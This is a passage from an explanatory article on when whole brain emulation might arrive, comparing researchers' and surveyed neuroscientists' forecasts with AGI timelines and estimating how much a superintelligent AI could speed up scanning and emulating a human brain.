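Schons expects an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse brain model could follow in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these estimates optimistic, and says the mouse model could easily take ten years longer and the human model 20 to 50. He expects the first human model to be generic rather than a copy of a particular person's brain, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

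Schons's dates also depend on funding. He thinks the small-brain stage needs about $100 million to replace scattered laboratory projects with an organised effort to record and map whole brains. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports a later estimate from Anders Sandberg, whose median date for the technology for human emulation to exist is 2064.

Neuroscientists as a group are more cautious. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them for a study published in 2025. The median forecasts for emulation were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The respondents probably know more about the biology than most AI forecasters, but few of them work on emulation, and knowing how memory works doesn't necessarily help predict how quickly microscopes and software will improve. Attempts to emulate the worm have also fallen short for decades,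 which may explain why the respondents' date for it is more than ten years later than Schons's date for a fly.

Even the earliest of these dates is later than many current forecasts for AGI. In February 2026, Alexander described a range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

The 2026 memo that counted the chips for an emulation compares the timelines for emulation and AGI. Its writer expects AGI within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and thinks Schons's dates for emulation are about right. On those assumptions, AGI almost certainly comes first. The writer says emulation could arrive sooner if it attracted the hundreds of billions of dollars that now go to AI, but doesn't expect this to happen before AGI.

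The order is less certain than the memo suggests if AI progress slows sharply. Forecasters have previously been wrong about AI by decades, and Schons's range for human emulation overlaps with the later forecasts for AGI. But AI progress would have to stall for a long time for emulation to come first, because emulation still needs several breakthroughs in measurement. AI also already does much of the work that people wanted from an emulated mind.

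### Whether AI could bring emulation forward

If AGI comes first, it might help people build a brain emulation much sooner. Software already does much of the tracing of neurons through brain images, and better AI could remove most of the remaining human labour. It could also design experiments and search for simpler models of cells.

Schons doubts that this will shorten the whole project much. Researchers have to handle real tissue, and chemical reactions take the same time however clever the person or machine supervising them is. Much of the skill is practical knowledge that people acquire over years in a laboratory. Dozens of steps also have to happen in order, so speeding up some leaves the others as bottlenecks.

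In a more extreme case, where superintelligent AI already exists and has about $10 billion to spend on equipment, the memo estimates that emulating a human would still take at least six months, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to study how synapses change. The team would then have to emulate at least one mouse, and probably several, to check that the scan had captured everything important. Scanning a human brain destroys it, so a missing measurement could not be recovered.

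The memo estimates that finishing the final scan in a year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes of a kind that doesn't yet exist, and between 1,500 and 4,000 workers or equivalent robots. A faster scan would need more microscopes and more workers or robots, and preparing the tissue would still take several weeks.

These two views are closer than they look, because Schons is thinking about AI as a tool in today's laboratories, while the memo is about AI that can do nearly all the thinking and direct a huge workforce. With that kind of AI, an emulation could come a year or a few years after AGI, much sooner than the neuroscientists in the survey expect. In both views, the delay would come mostly from physical work.

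The memo estimates that, in that case, spending an extra $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring the first emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, or nine days, because a superintelligent AI could quickly redo most of the research. The figure is a guess based on many other guesses, and it assumes that powerful AI arrives. If it doesn't, the same money could pay for all of Schons's first stage.
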